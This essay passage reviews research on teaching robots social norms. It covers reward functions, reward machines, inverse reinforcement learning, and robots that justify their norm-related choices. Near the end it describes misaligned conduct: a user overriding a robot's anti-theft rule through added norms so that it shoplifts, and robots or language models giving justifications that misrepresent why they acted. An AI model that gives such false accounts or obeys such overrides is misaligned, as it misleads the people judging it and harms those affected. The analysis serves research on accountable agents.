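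Rewards for individual norms also sped up learning, but Robby could violate one norm about the order of actions and still collect the rewards for the others. Tomic and colleagues therefore stopped these rewards after a violation or restarted the episode.

This design handles new objects better than new norms. The trained policy doesn't refer to the institution's norms, so Robby would need retraining if the store began to require payment before customers took the goods. Contradictory norms are even harder to handle, because no behavior fulfills them all and Robby never receives the full reward. Each norm gets an equal share of the reward, however serious it is, so the rewards for individual norms don't help Robby choose between them.

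Tomic and colleagues also acknowledge that their robots follow only one institution at a time. People in a store, by contrast, follow the norms of shopping while avoiding collisions and keeping their voices down.

### Switching between two policies

Institutions require somebody to write the norms down. Noothigattu and colleagues instead had an agent learn a constraint from examples, using the video game Pac-Man. They wanted it to play well without eating ghosts. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, the agent normally earns 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for eating all the dots and 200 for eating a "scared" ghost. It loses 500 points if it runs into any other ghost.

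A Pac-Man agent switches between two policies. One was trained to maximize points. The other is a constrained policy, trained on a reward function that inverse reinforcement learning inferred from demonstrations of the desired behavior. This function gave eating ghosts a weight of about −0.97, the largest of its four weights in size. An orchestrator chooses which policy to use at each moment. With one setting, Pac-Man leaves the ghosts alone, and with another it eats some and scores more points.

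Knoks and Slavkovik see it as a strength of the design that the agent has a goal besides acting morally, but they find no principled basis for calling its behavior moral. Two of the four inferred weights are positive, so the constrained policy is also optimized to do well at the game. The design has no separate moral reward by which to judge either policy.

This objection has practical consequences. If Pac-Man eats a ghost, the orchestrator's choice shows which policy was in control, but not whether a moral consideration was outweighed by a better one. The orchestrator also can't resolve a conflict between two norms if both are mixed into the constrained policy. If the community decided that eating ghosts was acceptable in self-defense, the designers would need new demonstrations, because the agent has no stored rule to which they could add an exception.

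Switching may also be awkward for norms that span several steps. Suppose a shopping robot's points-maximizing policy picks up a battery that the constrained policy would then pay for. The robot follows the norm only if the orchestrator hands control to the constrained policy before the robot reaches the door.

### Norms taught by correction

Malle and colleagues (2020) proposed a robot that stores norms in a form that people can correct one at a time. Its initial norms are stored in a table of contexts and actions, where each filled cell gives the force of one norm. Most cells are empty because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts. For planning, the norms of each context can form a separate MDP, and the robot switches MDPs when its context changes, such as when it goes from the hallway to a patient's room.

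Malle and colleagues want the robot to value some actions apart from the results it can predict. A nurse robot might deliver the same information politely or bluntly. If its reward depends only on whether the patient has the information, both ways earn the same reward. The designer could add a reward for the patient's happiness, but the robot would have to estimate how the patient feels. With a norm of politeness, it can rely on the community's judgment that politeness is worthwhile. A reward for polite actions would also work, but the designer would still need to learn from the community how large to make it.

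In the norm learning game, each kind of correction changes a different part of the table. A correction about the context teaches the robot to associate the right name with the features it can see, a new norm fills an empty cell, and a correction about priorities changes the forces.

Suppose entering a patient's room has a force of 0.7 and announcing oneself has a force of 0.5, so the robot walks in first. A teacher says that the announcement is more important, and the robot raises its force above 0.7. But the teacher may have wanted the robot to announce itself before entering, and force measures importance rather than order. Malle and colleagues note that such corrections often mean "do X before Y", and suggest using linear temporal logic to represent them.

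The robot can also compare corrections from many teachers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification. This could reveal a disagreement in the community that the robot would otherwise average away, but it doesn't show which side is right. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an extreme case from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Its best policy is to ask a companion and do what the companion says. Malle's robot starts with norms that many people share, which makes it less dependent on any one teacher, but it would still learn a bad norm if most of its teachers held it.

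The table is among the easiest of these designs to update, since a correction can change a single number. Prohibitions may need more work, because many apply in several contexts. If a hospital banned robots from photographing patients, a teacher who corrected a robot in the hallway would change only the hallway's norms, and the robot might still photograph patients in their rooms.

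## Can a reward function express a norm?

Most of the hybrid designs keep norms separate from the task reward. Arnold and colleagues gave a formal reason for this, arguing that some norms can't be written as an ordinary reward function. Even when a suitable reward exists, a robot may be unable to learn it from what it observes, and a reward that works in one building may fail in another.

Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that rewards have meaning only in how they rank the available policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward function therefore expresses a norm if every policy that keeps the norm scores higher than every policy that breaks it.

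### A choice that depends on the past

Arnold and colleagues describe a world with three states, which can be pictured as a hospital robot's route from a kitchen (s₀) through a hallway (s₁) to a ward (s₂). From the kitchen or the ward, the robot can only enter the hallway, and from the hallway it can go to either one. One norm requires it to go on to the ward if it came from the kitchen. The other forbids it to go back to the ward if it came from there, so it must go to the kitchen, and the right choice in the hallway alternates between the two.

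A policy without memory treats every visit to the hallway the same way. Arnold and colleagues conclude that it will break the norms half the time. That is true if one compares a fixed choice with the alternating choices of a robot that behaves correctly, but a robot that acts on its own fixed choice does worse. If it always turns toward the ward, its first turn is right, but it then shuttles between the hallway and the ward, and every later turn is wrong. If it always turns toward the kitchen, it never reaches the ward, and every turn is wrong. In the long run, the best memoryless policy is to flip a coin, which breaks the norms half the time.

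For any Markov reward, some memoryless policy that assigns one action to each state does at least as well as every other policy. Both policies of this kind break the norms here, so no Markov reward on these three states can make the alternating policy better than all the others. A Markov reward can make alternating optimal only if both turns are equally good, as when every action earns zero. The robot has no other choices to make, so every policy is then optimal, including those that break the norms.

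One bit of memory solves the problem. Suppose the state also records which end of the hallway the robot came from. The designer can then give +1 for each correct turn and −1 for each wrong one. If the robot starts in the kitchen and γ is 0.9, the expected totals are:

| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Alternate | 4.74 |
| Flip a coin | 0 |
| Always turn toward the ward | −2.94 |
| Always turn toward the kitchen | −4.74 |

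### The consent experiment

Kasenberg and colleagues tested a similar problem in a simulation of a care robot. The robot should give care if and only if the person's latest signal was consent. In linear temporal logic (LTL), half of the norm reads

G(consentGiven → ((X careGiven) U consentWithdrawn))

which means that whenever the person consents, the robot must give care from the next step until the person withdraws consent. The other half is the mirror image.

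The state recorded whether the robot gave care at the previous step and whether the person was giving or withdrawing consent at the current one. At each step, the person had a 0.1 probability of giving consent, a 0.1 probability of withdrawing it, and a 0.8 probability of giving no signal. The state did not record the person's current wishes.

In each of 500 trials, a planner that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A standard program for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inferred a reward function and a policy from them, and this policy then controlled another 30 runs of 30 steps each. In every trial, it chose the wrong action in 30% to 70% of the steps, either giving care without consent or withholding care the person wanted.

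Kasenberg and colleagues blame the lack of memory, but the state in their setup includes the robot's last action, which a robot that has followed the norm so far can use as its memory. It gives care when the person consents, stops when the person withdraws consent, and otherwise repeats its last action. This policy needs only the current state, so a Markov reward can express it by giving +1 for the policy's action in each state and −1 for the other action.

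The IRL program could not have found this reward, because it assigned a value to each of the six states and none to actions. The robot's choice affects only whether the next state records care, and the signals arrive at random whatever the robot does. So if giving care is better in one state, it is better in all six. A reward on states alone can only favor constant care, no care, or neither. Constant care and no care are each wrong about half the time, which fits the results. The experiment therefore shows the limits of one narrow class of rewards, and the three-state example is better evidence for the general claim.

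The loophole is also fragile, because a robot that gave care by mistake would repeat the mistake until the next signal. A robot that remembered the signal itself could recover at the next step.

Kasenberg and colleagues say that norm inference could in principle find the consent norm, because the demonstrator followed an LTL formula. But the formula is so complex that the search would take a long time. They mention a faster method, but it handles only norms that a program can check within a fixed number of steps, and consent may last indefinitely. So although IRL failed in the experiment, the results don't show that norm inference would work.

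### Looking for norms where there are none

The researchers also ran the reverse test, in which norm inference learned from an agent that only maximized reward. Each of the 50 trials used a four-by-four grid, with each cell's reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent demonstrated its best policy in 30 runs of 30 steps, with a 20% chance at each step of moving in an unintended direction. Norm inference turned these runs into LTL formulas about the cells, and an apprentice followed the formulas. In many cases, the apprentice collected about as much reward as the demonstrator.

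Kasenberg and colleagues present their argument as a wager. A robot may fail badly if it looks for Markov rewards in the behavior of someone who follows a norm, but it loses little if it looks for norms in the behavior of a reward maximizer.

The grids probably make this assumption look safer than it is. When each cell has a fixed reward, the best policy is usually to find a good cell and stay near it, which a short formula can describe. Household tasks often involve trading off time, noise and battery charge, which would be harder to describe that way.

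### Adding the missing fact to the state

An obvious reply is that the designer should have included the person's current wishes in the state. Kasenberg and colleagues consider three ways to make this reply work in general.

Designers could try to foresee every fact about the past that might matter to a norm. Kasenberg and colleagues say this is virtually the same as knowing the norms already, so the robot would not need IRL. That seems too strong, because a designer could have a robot record what people have agreed to without knowing the local norms of consent. But any designer would miss some facts, such as whose turn it is to choose the music in a particular family.

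Designers could instead include the robot's whole history in the state, but then the robot would never be in the same state twice and could not apply what it had learned in one state to another. Arnold and colleagues suggest either merging histories that are morally alike ("moral grouping") or dividing a state only where the past makes a moral difference, as the extra bit does in the hallway ("moral splitting"). They think either process would have to come from outside IRL.

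Finally, the robot could learn what to remember while it learns the reward. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that this could work. Norm inference already does it, because the automaton for each candidate norm stores only the history that the norm requires. They suggest that recurrent neural networks might do it too, though they doubt that a memory nobody can interpret is suitable for ethics.

A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. It can retain a signal of consent even if no designer has defined consent, so designers no longer have to list the relevant facts in advance. The reward must also depend on the past. A recurrent robot in the hallway could alternate, but a reward on the original three states would not favor alternating. A learned reward model therefore needs its own memory.

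The network must also learn what to retain. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks by whether the reward guides the steps that should update the memory. A care robot whose only feedback was a weekly rating would have trouble learning that the moment to remember was when a patient withdrew consent.

Designers can also build the memory into the reward with a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state as events occur and gives rewards that depend on its state. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a reward machine has enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one, so that standard learning algorithms can use it. The hallway bit, with its +1 and −1, is a reward machine with two states.

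An ordinary reward machine can't count without limit, as Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*. If a robot must return as many cups as it borrows, its reward machine would need another state for each additional cup. Donnelly and colleagues write such rewards in a language with built-in memory. In a house with 12 cups, though, a machine with 13 states would be enough.

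### Learning the memory from behavior

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, extend IRL to learn this kind of memory. Their method infers a reward machine from an expert's behavior without seeing the rewards or the machine's states. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have put the machine in different states. In the hallway, an expert turns one way after the kitchen and the other way after the ward, so the machine needs at least two states. A logic solver searches for the smallest machine that assigns the two histories in every such pair to different states.

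Histories up to some finite length are provably enough to recover the machine, up to equivalence. The learned machine may differ from the true one, but it leads to the same behavior in that environment.

The 2025 method still requires someone to label the relevant features of each state. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) learn the labels as well. The history length that they prove sufficient is

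number of world states × (maximum number of machine states)²

For the hallway, with two machine states, this is 3 × 2², or 12 steps. For a library with 50 squares and a machine with three states, it is 50 × 3², or 450 steps. The number of possible histories of that length is enormous, so the researchers also let the learner request extensions of particular histories. Their examples are small grids, and they assume that the learner has an accurate model of the environment and of how the expert would act after each history.

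In principle, this largely answers the 2018 objection, because IRL can learn a reward together with the memory it needs. It also brings the two sides closer, because a learned reward machine is much like the automaton for an LTL norm. The main difference is that the learned machine's states have no names, so the robot could not identify one of them as meaning "the patient has consented".

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

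Other tasks have the same problem as the hallway. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the robot may choose any of four directions but must then stick to it.

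A smaller example shows why this fails. Suppose a robot meets two people in a corridor and may pass them on either side, provided it passes both on the same side. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first person on the left and on the right, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards for the second person. The totals are:

- consistent policies: L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂
- inconsistent policies: L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂

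The total rewards of the two consistent policies add up to the same sum as those of the two inconsistent policies. The designer therefore can't choose rewards that make both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones.

The designer could avoid the problem by rewarding only passes on the right, so the limit matters little if one acceptable way of behaving is enough. It matters more when a robot learns from people. If some people always pass on the left and others always on the right, a robot that fits a single Markov reward to all of them may learn that the side never matters. Recording which side the robot chose first would solve this, as in the hallway.

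Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Human norms are not random sets of policies, so we can't infer from these results what share of norms Markov rewards cannot express. The researchers also give an efficient algorithm that, for a known, finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

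Abel and Ho's 2026 overview overstates the theorem by implying that every finite environment has a task no reward function can express. In an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest expresses any set of acceptable policies.

Using several reward functions at once removes this limit. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some combination of Markov rewards can characterize any set of policies that name one action for each state. In the corridor, one score could give +1 for passing the first person on the left and −1 for passing the second on the left, and another could do the reverse. The robot is consistent exactly when neither total is negative. But it then has to keep both totals from going negative instead of maximizing a single number.

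### When a ranking becomes a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies the conditions under which a reward can represent a designer's goals. It starts from preferences among histories, including gambles that lead to different histories with certain probabilities. Four of its conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: the designer prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
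- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into A and B, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four are enough to give every history h a utility u(h). The reward for a step is then the difference that it makes:

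reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

A designer whose preferences meet the four conditions can therefore always express those preferences as a reward, but the reward may depend on the entire history.

A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, called temporal γ-indifference. It holds when the utilities satisfy

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Putting the same step before two histories can then shrink or remove the difference between them but can't reverse it. The hallway norms do reverse it. Going on to the ward is better after the kitchen and worse after the ward.

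Some norms violate continuity, one of the first four conditions. Suppose a designer prefers a fast delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to an injury, but thinks that no gain in speed justifies any risk of injury. Continuity requires some risk of injury at which a fast delivery would be exactly as good as a slow one without that risk. An absolute prohibition allows no such risk.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues could reproduce a strict order of values with weights because they worked with one finite MDP at a time, where differences in risk can't be arbitrarily small. An environment with smaller differences in risk could require larger weights.

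A limit on average disturbance can violate independence. A plan that exceeds the limit ranks below a quieter plan. But if the designer mixes each plan with doing nothing, both mixtures may stay within the limit, and the noisier one may rank higher because it gets more done.

A designer could also give a utility of 1 to every history that follows a norm and 0 to every other history. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) objects that this kind of approach is circular. Critics make a similar objection when philosophers turn duties into rankings of outcomes. The paper keeps an agent's mission separate from its obligations, and says that designing a reward to balance obligations and permissions is "full of pitfalls".

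### Norms without a deadline

Discounting makes it hard to express norms about what a robot must eventually do or must always do. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't choose a discounted reward that is guaranteed to capture the goal of eventually reaching a certain state, or the goal of never entering an unsafe one. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

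Suppose that a robot must return a lost wallet. A quick method takes one step but has a 5% chance of losing the wallet for good, while a slow method takes 100 steps and always works. If all that matters is that the owner eventually gets the wallet back, the slow method is better. With a reward of 1 for returning it, the values are:

| γ | Quick method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.00003 |
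| 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.905 |
| 0.9999 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

The robot chooses the slow method only at the highest of these discount factors. If that method took 1,000 steps, its value at 0.9999 would fall to about 0.905 and the robot would choose the quick method again. For any discount factor below 1, a long enough delay reverses the choice, so the designer needs to know how long each method takes before choosing γ.

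A designer could instead use the average reward per step over an unlimited time. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this does not always work with a Markov reward. Its example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. After the visit, the car goes back to what it was doing before, so its long-run average is the same as if it had never gone. A reward machine solves this by counting visits and giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one. The paper provides a general translation from LTL into such reward machines. However, a car that waits a million steps before refueling gets the same long-run average as one that goes immediately.

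A robot can learn the best policy for these rewards only in the limit of unbounded experience. Alur and colleagues proved that, for goals such as never entering an unsafe state, no learning algorithm can guarantee in advance a limit on how many poor policies it will go through, even a limit that only probably holds. The problem comes from the goal itself, so it affects explicit norms as much as rewards. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) avoids it by changing the logic so that later events count for less, as they do in Kasenberg and colleagues' violation cost.

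Most social norms are probably less open-ended. The obligations in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) include paying a cleaner within the next 30 steps. A reward machine can count down from 30 and give a penalty if the agent hasn't paid in time. The designer can choose γ to suit that deadline.

### Taking a reward to a new setting

Ng and Russell argued for learning a reward function rather than copying behavior, partly on the grounds that rewards transfer better. Whether they do depends on what the reward describes. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, but not by the same reward in all of them.

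For example, suppose library staff think a robot that always disturbs readers is exactly as bad as one that always blocks doorways, and that both are worse than a robot that does neither. If each trip passes one reader and one doorway, the two penalties must be equal. In a building where each trip passes one reader and two doorways, the penalty for blocking a doorway must be half the penalty for disturbing a reader, so no single pair of penalties works in both buildings.

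The problem arises because the staff are ranking whole policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses preferences about histories, without reference to any environment. If those preferences satisfy all five conditions, the same reward and discounts represent them in every environment. The staff would do better to decide how bad one blocked doorway is compared with one disturbed reader, and accept that a policy's total penalty will differ between buildings.

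Arnold and colleagues raise another difficulty for rewards a robot learns by observation. The robot can't control which situations other people face, so it may never see the right way to behave in some of them. A norm such as "stop when the patient withdraws consent" applies even in rooms where the robot has never watched anyone give care. A reward that depends on the patient's latest signal would apply there too, but one learned separately for each square of the floor would not.

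## Must a robot be able to state and reason with its norms?

Suppose designers overcame all these difficulties, and a robot's reward function made it act exactly like a person who follows the local norms. The robot queues, lowers its voice at night and stops when a patient withdraws consent, but it can't name any of the norms it follows. Arnold and colleagues think people would still need it to explain what it is doing.

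### The argument from accountability

In their view, people judge an action partly by things they can't see in the behavior itself. They illustrate this with someone opening a fire hydrant:

- Intentions: what the agent means to do affects which results others blame on it, such as a flooded street.
- Reasons: the agent may want water, want to put out a fire, or want to save a house.
- Norms: putting out the fire may conflict with limits on water use during a drought.
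- Counterfactuals: people want to know what else the agent could have done, and whether it would take the same risk on an ordinary day.

Behavior can also mislead an observer about which norm someone is following. When a person is in pain, one helper calls a nurse and another rushes over to hold the person's hand. Both may be following the same norm of attending to people in pain.

Arnold and colleagues then consider a robot standing in line. If someone asks what it is doing, it might say that this is what it learned standing in line means, that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. The first answer only describes the robot's training, while the last appeals to a norm that also applies to the questioner, who can therefore dispute it, perhaps by pointing out that customers here take numbered tickets. Arnold and colleagues want people to be able to correct a robot in this way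 while it is still acting, before a mistake leads to others.

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) also treats accountability as a dialogue. The person who hears the account judges it, and that judgment may establish a new norm for the agent. The paper adds that agents must answer "why" questions and questions about what would have happened otherwise.

The difficulty with this argument is that answering questions and changing course when someone objects are also behavior. A robot that behaved exactly like a norm-following person would do both, so nobody could tell from the outside that anything was missing. The argument therefore can't show that reward is unable to produce a robot that explains its actions. It does raise the question of whether the explanations are true. A robot could recite the rule about lines while something else, such as the density of the crowd, controlled its movements.

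### What a single number can carry

Knoks and Slavkovik examine rewards with the tools of metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies the concepts shared by morality, law, self-interest and other sources of standards. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, they describe four main categories of such concepts and ask which parts of a reinforcement learner each could describe:

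| Category | Examples | Can it describe actions and policies? | Can it describe a reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, forbidden | yes | no |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better, worse | yes | yes |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate | yes | no |
| Reasons | a reason for, a reason against | no | yes, with problems |

On this reading, an action is right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward. The reward itself can only make the action good or bad to some degree, or count as a reason for or against it.

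Fittingness depends on why an agent responds as it does. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is fitting, but giving the same amount because most doctors have brown eyes is not. We can't tell from the imaginary robot's behavior whether its responses are fitting in this sense. But when Knoks and Slavkovik discuss reinforcement learning, they call an action fitting simply because it belongs to the best policy. That seems too lenient, since an agent could choose the best action for irrelevant reasons.

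Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating a reward as a reason. An action usually has several reasons for and against it, while a reward function gives each step only one number. They also doubt that one can always add reasons up, because reasons differ in kind. Smoking a cigarette is good for you because it gives pleasure and bad for you because it harms your health, but a reward of −4 for smoking would record neither fact.

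Suppose a hospital robot interrupts a nurse to report that a patient has fallen. The designer gives +10 for the report and −3 for the interruption, so the robot receives 7, the same reward it gets for delivering a parcel without disturbing anybody. The robot acted rightly both times, but it owes the nurse an apology for the interruption, and the total of 7 doesn't record the reason for apologizing. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child, and the broken promise still explains why the rescuer feels the need to apologize.

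A designer can keep the +10 and the −3 as separate, labeled rewards, much as the ordered-reward designs do for different values. The robot could then mention both. So Knoks and Slavkovik's argument counts much more against storing only the total than against using rewards in general.

Labels would let the robot point to the fall if the nurse asks why it was right to interrupt, but they would not explain why a fall is a reason to do anything. That explanation has to come from a moral theory, perhaps one about suffering or dignity. Knoks and Slavkovik note that people with opposing theories can give the same answer to the nurse's question. A robot could therefore account for most of what it does without taking a side in moral philosophy.

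### Do norms come in degrees?

Knoks and Slavkovik hold that good and bad come in degrees but right and wrong do not. Rewards also come in degrees, so they conclude that a reward can't represent a deontic category. But Malle and colleagues grade norms by force, with "required" stronger than "expected". Knoks and Slavkovik give "required" as an example of a deontic category, so the two views appear to contradict each other.

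Most of the contradiction disappears once the force of a single norm is distinguished from the overall verdict on an action. Malle's ratings measure how strong the demand of a single norm is. Knoks and Slavkovik treat right and wrong as overall verdicts that take every relevant norm and fact into account, and they accept that one reason can favor an action more strongly than another. The home-care robot that couldn't reach its supervisor should give the drug because the norm of relieving severe pain had the greater force, but it makes no sense to call that verdict 90% right. A norm's force works like the weight of a reason, which a number can represent.

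Skipping something a community requires seems wrong, but skipping something it merely suggests hardly does, even without a good reason. A planner that adds up violations penalizes both and picks the option with the lowest total penalty, so it doesn't need a threshold for wrongness. But the robot needs one to answer a patient who asks whether it did something wrong, and Malle's ratings don't provide one.

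### A robot that answers questions about its norms

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a system that gives the kind of account that Arnold's group asked for. In their test scenario, a robot shops for somebody who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it has only enough money for one of them. It has two rules, written in a version of linear temporal logic that can refer to objects:

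- Never leave the store holding something you haven't bought.
- Leave the store holding as many things as possible.

The violation cost of a rule is the number of objects for which the robot breaks it. Each rule also has a weight and a priority. The robot uses the weights to trade off rules of equal priority, but no gain on a lower-priority rule can justify breaking a higher-priority one. The rule against theft has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

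A person can ask the robot what rules it follows, what it did and which rules it broke. For a "why" question, the program goes through three steps:

1. It checks whether the question assumes something false. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have been otherwise. If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
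3. It constructs an alternative course of action and compares the violations with those of the real one.

For example, if someone asks why the robot didn't leave with both items, it says that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. When the person asks how, it describes buying the watch and walking out with the unpaid glasses, which it says would be worse than leaving without the watch. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking a more important rule.

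The researchers tested these answers on 89 people recruited online, each of whom read five transcripts. They compared the full answers with two simpler versions. One gave vague replies, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules, and never named the rules. The other had the same content as the full answers but translated the logic almost symbol by symbol. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. In this table, a p-value below 0.05 counts as a significant advantage for the full answers:

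| Statement | Variance explained by version | Against vague answers | Against literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 25% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 28% | p = 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way | 12% | p = 0.060 | p = 0.004 |

Kasenberg and colleagues say that the results confirmed their hypotheses about trust, but the advantage over vague answers was not quite statistically significant. The ratings also measure whether people feel they understand the robot. Asking people to predict what the robot will do in another store would be a stricter test.

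In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), the same researchers let people change the robot's norms by talking to it. A person can add a norm by saying "You must not leave the store" and remove it by saying "You may leave the store." They can also say "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything" and ask what the robot would have done. The robot answers that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. If the person then says "Make it so," the supposed change is applied to the robot's actual norms.

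The ease with which users can correct the robot also lets them misuse it. New norms take priority over old ones, so if a user repeated the instruction to leave with everything, it would presumably outrank the rule against theft, and the robot would shoplift. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that designers could let only trusted users remove norms, or make some moral norms impossible to remove. Neither measure would stop this user, who overrides the rule against theft without removing it. The designer would also have to restrict who can add norms and at what priority.

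The system also assumes that each action always has the same result, so it can't yet explain a bad outcome that was due to chance. Its language component handles only simple combinations of conditions. The researchers had not put the system on a physical robot.

This robot is also, in effect, a reward maximizer. It plans by minimizing violation cost with standard methods for maximizing reward, and a designer could call the negative of that cost a reward. It can answer questions because each rule remains a separate item with words attached, and the planner uses the same items as the program that produces the answers. The accountability argument therefore supports representing norms explicitly, but it is not a reason to avoid maximization.

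### Whether justifications preserve trust

A justification explains why an agent acted and also names a norm that made the action appropriate. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), which draws on work by Malle and Phillips, gives the example of flattering a depressed friend about a haircut. The flattery violates the norm of honesty, but one could justify it by citing the norm of supporting a friend's mental health.

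*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, on robots that broke one norm to keep another. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. The paper concludes that people blame a robot for a particular violation while appreciating its general competence to make trustworthy decisions.

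Trust has several parts, and an explanation may repair only some of them. In *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle describes a study in which people sorted 41 words and phrases related to trust, and 74% of them made four or more groups. Malle distinguishes competence and reliability from three moral dimensions: being ethical, transparent and benevolent. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), an explanation that blamed an error repaired every measured dimension of trustworthiness. One that said the partner had made a choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability and left its perceived benevolence and integrity damaged. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

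That result is a bad sign for robots that resolve norm conflicts, because they break norms by choice. It may not contradict the larger set of experiments, since an agent can explain a choice without naming a norm that the choice upheld.

Refusals are a milder case. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Their trust recovered better over time if the robot explained its refusal. But they had to use the robot for some fires, so the study doesn't show whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

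*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found less effect from how a robot framed its morally ambiguous behavior, whether as good, logical, normal, or in its own or others' interests. On video, the choice of frame had no significant effect. In person, people held the robot less responsible when it described behavior related to liberty and oppression as normal, but the frame had no significant effect on trust. Calling an action normal or good may have little effect if the robot doesn't say which norm was involved.

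### Justifications from a language model

Supporters of learned behavior can reply that a robot doesn't need stored norms to justify itself. The designer could leave the learned policy unchanged and add a language model that describes what the robot does. If the robot went around a study group, the model could generate the explanation that one shouldn't disturb people who are reading. It could handle a much wider range of questions than the Tufts system.

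When a robot cites a norm to explain a detour, that norm may have had nothing to do with why it took the detour. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, from normative reasons, which justify the action whether or not anyone acted on them. They argue that programs that explain an opaque model after the event are presented as giving motivating reasons but give normative ones at most.

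One such program, LIME, fits a linear formula to a single decision. If a model refuses Steve a loan, LIME builds a formula that would also have refused him, and reports factors such as his income and debts. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different formula, because a straight line can match a curve near one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues call such an explanation a rationalization.

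Suppose a robot has learned a penalty for noise of n², where n is the number of people nearby. Near n = 1, the best straight-line approximation is 2n − 1. It gives the correct penalty of 1 for one person, but for five people it gives 9 instead of 25. Someone who mistook the approximation for the robot's rule would badly underestimate how quiet the robot will be in a crowd.

This geometry doesn't apply directly to a language model, which is not a linear formula. But a similar problem arises if the model's only inputs are the scene and the action, because many norms would fit the same detour. For example, a robot might be quiet in a patient's room at night because its policy responds to dim lights, while the language model's justification is that the robot is letting the patient sleep. That is a good justification, but the robot will still wake a patient who naps in the afternoon, when the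 room is bright.

A false justification could restore trust as well as a true one if people find it plausible, but they don't always. In a study that Vonasch of the University of Canterbury co-wrote, an agent offered people a cookie and $2, and justified the offer by saying it had eaten cookies with friends. When the agent was a robot, people found this implausible, suspected hidden risks or bad intentions, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. A language model that has learned from human writing could easily produce justifications like this.

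People may also object if they discover that a robot invented its justification. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked 498 people to judge one of three kinds of robot deception. They generally approved of a robot that misrepresented facts about the outside world. They didn't approve of one that appeared to have an ability or internal state it lacked, and they disapproved most of one that concealed an ability or state it had. A robot that cites a norm it doesn't use also misrepresents its internal state, though the study didn't test this case.

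Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust an opaque system if it is reliable and there are good normative reasons for what it does. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. Conversely, a perfectly transparent program for allocating donated organs would lose people's trust if it penalized patients who drive red sports cars. An American appeals court reviews whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. By Babic and colleagues' standard, a hospital could justify its robot's behavior, so the robot wouldn't have to.

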